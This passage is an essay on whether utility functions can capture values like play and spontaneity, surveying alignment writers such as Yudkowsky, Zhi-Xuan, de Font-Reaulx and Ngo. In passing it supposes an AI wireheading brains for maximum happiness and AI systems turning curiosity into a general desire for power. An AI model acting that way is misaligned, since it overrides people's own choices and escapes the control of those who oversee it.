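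According to Arbital, we can't reduce the items on this list to one another just because one often leads to another. A little more freedom may make people happier, so an AI that cared only about happiness and had little power might give them some. With enough power, it would find something more effective, such as keeping a large number of brains at maximum happiness. Likewise, if play mattered only because it produced new ideas, a machine that could supply them would make play unnecessary, and most people would think they had lost something. Arbital warns against such reductions, citing Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of sensory input, an idea closely related to his curiosity rewards.

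In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. His example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. It would explore only as far as that helped it find the best option.

Suppose a woman has a thousand free evenings and ten possible walks, and her utility function gives each walk a fixed value that she can learn by trying it. She maximizes her total utility by trying each walk once and taking the best one on the remaining 990 evenings. If we add a large enough bonus for a change, like the tea drinker's, she will alternate between the two best and never see the other eight again. A better function might reward walks she hasn't taken for a while, but then she would take other walks in June, when she would gladly take the river path every night. Each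 correction is easy to write, but it is hard to know when we have made enough.

Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*, a set of rules for imagining a future worth living in, includes several that restrict what a helpful machine may do. People should not know exactly what improvements are coming. Extra options can make them worse off. More powerful beings should not arrange people's lives so thoroughly that people no longer need to imagine and plan their own futures. He quotes George Orwell's complaint that the inhabitants of perfect worlds seem to have "no spontaneous gaiety", and adds that the state could not create it by hiring clowns.

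He suggests choosing good, stable rules that apply to everyone and then leaving individual lives alone. The utility function would guide the choice of rules but not how anyone spends an afternoon. This resembles the planner who kept her diary empty from two to five, except that someone else keeps the diary. It could suit the teacher's neighbour, who can forget about aimlessness if a machine handles the phone and the sheet music. If the machine also chose her notes, it would be scripting her playing, much as the neuroscientists programmed Peter Walsh's walk.

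*No easy eutopia* considers a later version of the fragility question, namely whether only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what the best possible future could. It compares futures using gambles, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the traveller's liking for Bangkok. The best future is more than twice as good as a second future if a gamble with equal chances of the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the second future for certain. We could use the same test to ask how much a safe and comfortable future would lose if it had no room for whim. But someone who can't compare safety with whim at all won't be able to answer.

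### Thick concepts and incommensurable values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that human values are rich but doubt that a utility function is the right way to represent them. They begin with the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The usual model adds up a separate reward for each step:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where s is the person's situation and a is what she does in it. Such a sum can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise, because that depends on what she said earlier. Spontaneity raises the same difficulty. Whether a left turn is spontaneous depends partly on whether she had already settled on it, so a reward for turning left must be blind to this unless the description of the corner includes her past plans.

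A utility function over whole afternoons can include those plans, but unless we limit its form, it can be as uninformative as the weekly table of drinks.

Their second objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale on which to compare them. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

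A small improvement to one of two options can show whether someone finds them equally good or can't compare them. If an afternoon of wandering and a concert are equally good to her, a free ice cream at the concert should make her choose the concert. If she still can't rank them, they were not equally good to her before. No single utility function can then represent her preferences, just as none can represent those of Sen's walker, who couldn't rank two streets. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, likewise objects that utility functions run into difficulty when someone has several objectives that can't be reduced to one another.

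The third objection concerns thick concepts like "kind" and "cruel". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can't simply observe whether something fits such a concept. This is a problem for an engineer who hopes to add "playful" to a list of features and give it a weight, as she would with distance or price. For example, a reader has to compare a research paper with what researchers in the field already know to judge whether it is novel. Similarly, we have to know what a child is trying to do to judge whether her hop is playful, since she may be hopping because she stubbed her toe.

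A defender of utility theory can let a program make these judgements first and then feed the results into the utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that this approach has much in its favour, but the function would still have to rank every option, and it would not record why one value outweighed another. They instead propose a model with three stages. First, a separate procedure evaluates the options for each value. Second, the person compares the results where she can and leaves other options unranked. Third, she uses this incomplete ranking to decide what to do.

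For the woman with a free afternoon, one procedure might rank her options by company, another by beauty and a third by how much they leave open. She might then rank a picnic with friends above a walk with a dull cousin, but leave the picnic unranked against wandering alone. In the model, she has some room for whim when options are unranked, because she can take either. She has less room when she can rank them, although people also act on whims when they know which option is better.

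Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models might supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful", because the models learn how people use those words. They present the three stages as part of a research agenda, so we don't yet know whether the three-stage model would predict how someone spends an afternoon better than a utility function does.

### Stimulation and self-direction

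Researchers also try to give language models a richer picture of what people value by labeling text with the ten basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Two of these, stimulation and self-direction, are close to play and spontaneity. Stimulation covers excitement, novelty and challenge, while self-direction covers independent thought and action, including choosing, creating and exploring. A message suggesting that two friends catch the next train and see where it goes would probably get both labels.

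The labels record the writer's preference for the train, and also suggest why she likes the idea and what else she might like. Schwartz also arranged his values in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Stimulation is roughly opposite security, so we can guess that she minds less than most people about not having booked a hotel.

But the labels don't distinguish ways of pursuing the same value. Someone who books a parachute jump six months ahead and follows a training schedule is also seeking excitement and challenge. A machine with only the labels might fill the family's empty holiday with white-water rafting. Schwartz defined values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations, which fits the parachutist better than the friends skimming stones. A designer can learn from a label that novelty or independence matters to someone, but not whether she wants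 to pursue it or leave room for it.

### What a child values a sticker for

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that utility functions leave out when a person values one thing for the sake of another. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't represent that she values the first for the sake of the second.

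He proposes a network of causes and effects in which outcomes get value from what they lead to:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is the value of an outcome o in itself. Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value the person gets from x.

Suppose two children can get a sticker only by walking round the spiral. One, the collector, values the sticker at 4 and the walk itself at 0. The other, the player, values the walk itself at 4 and the sticker at 0. Walking raises the chance of a sticker from 0 to 1, so the walk's total utility is 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4 for the collector and 4 + 0 = 4 for the player. If an adult gives them both stickers at the door, the walk's utility falls to 0 for the collector, who goes home, but stays at 4 for the player, who still walks round the spiral.

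A utility function that already had an entry for walking with a sticker in hand could also predict this. The network's advantage is that we can work out the entry from what each child values and why. De Font-Reaulx thinks this solves the larger problem that people never get the chance to show most of their values in their behaviour. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

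For this reason, de Font-Reaulx rejects Yudkowsky's view that human values are irreducibly complex. His network shows how a few basic values can generate many others, as when a concern for health leads to a dislike of scorpions. But it doesn't show how many basic values there are, because r(o) might be above zero for every item on Frankena's list, including adventure, which people don't like out of a concern for health.

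The network also has trouble with a child engaged in striving play. During the game she really wants the sticker, and walks carefully so she doesn't miss the last turn. In the network, the walk gets its value from the sticker it leads to, but for this child, trying to get the sticker matters because it leads to an enjoyable walk. We can add "trying to get the sticker" as a cause of the walk, so that the trying gets its value from the walk. But the sticker itself is still worth 0, so the network doesn't explain why she is so careful near the end. It needs to give the sticker a value that lasts only as long as the game, like the chess player's inner function. De Font-Reaulx supports his proposal with examples and with research on how brains compute expected value, but reports no experiment that tests it.

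### Defining a value can change it

So far the person's values have been treated as fixed. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how values may change as a person, or an AI, makes sense of them. Value systematisation means coming to see one's earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest example is a utilitarian who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. Another is a child who wants to win games and grows into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

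Ngo thinks systematising values involves a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning keeping the values one already has. Suppose a woman likes unplanned walks, practical jokes and improvising at the piano, and decides that novelty is what she really values in all of them. This is simpler and covers most cases. But if she takes it seriously, she may give up a river path she likes because she has seen it before. A program biased towards simple reward functions could also infer that she values novelty, and a machine that acted on this would keep sending her somewhere new.

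A playful person doesn't have to systematise her values. Ngo observes that people feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but hardly ever their taste in food, and whims seem more like tastes than moral principles. People's values can also become narrower, as when someone who cares about friendship in general comes to care mainly about particular friends. Ngo worries mainly about AI systems, which might turn curiosity and a liking for new tools into a general desire for power, although he gives reasons to expect them to systematise less than people do.

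Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend), argues in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) against settling too early on what a value is. He accepts that a precise definition makes analysis easier, but he thinks our present concepts of value are only starting points, and that limiting the inquiry to one of them would stop the idea from developing. He also doubts that a human value occupies one place in a mind. Friendship, for example, consists partly in noticing a friend across the street more readily than an acquaintance, and partly in skills and habits that require the friend's company.

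Benson-Tilsen's most useful example here is the value of parliamentary government. Someone who holds this value wants a parliament to decide on budgets and laws, including questions that nobody has thought of yet, without necessarily wanting a particular budget or law. He says that this is not naturally a ranking of possible worlds. We could construct a ranking afterwards from what the parliament decided, but doing so in advance might require simulating all its debates.

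Someone who values an open afternoon cares about how she comes to do things, whatever they turn out to be. After a month of such afternoons, an observer could rank the ones she had above the ones she might have had. He would have to predict her every whim to write that ranking beforehand. A machine designed only to protect her afternoons would not need the ranking, since it could keep them free without knowing how she would spend them.

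Leaving the concept of value open is a drawback, because nobody can test a theory in which value is not yet defined. The formula with β is crude, but the observer knew from it to watch what the child does when lunch is ready.
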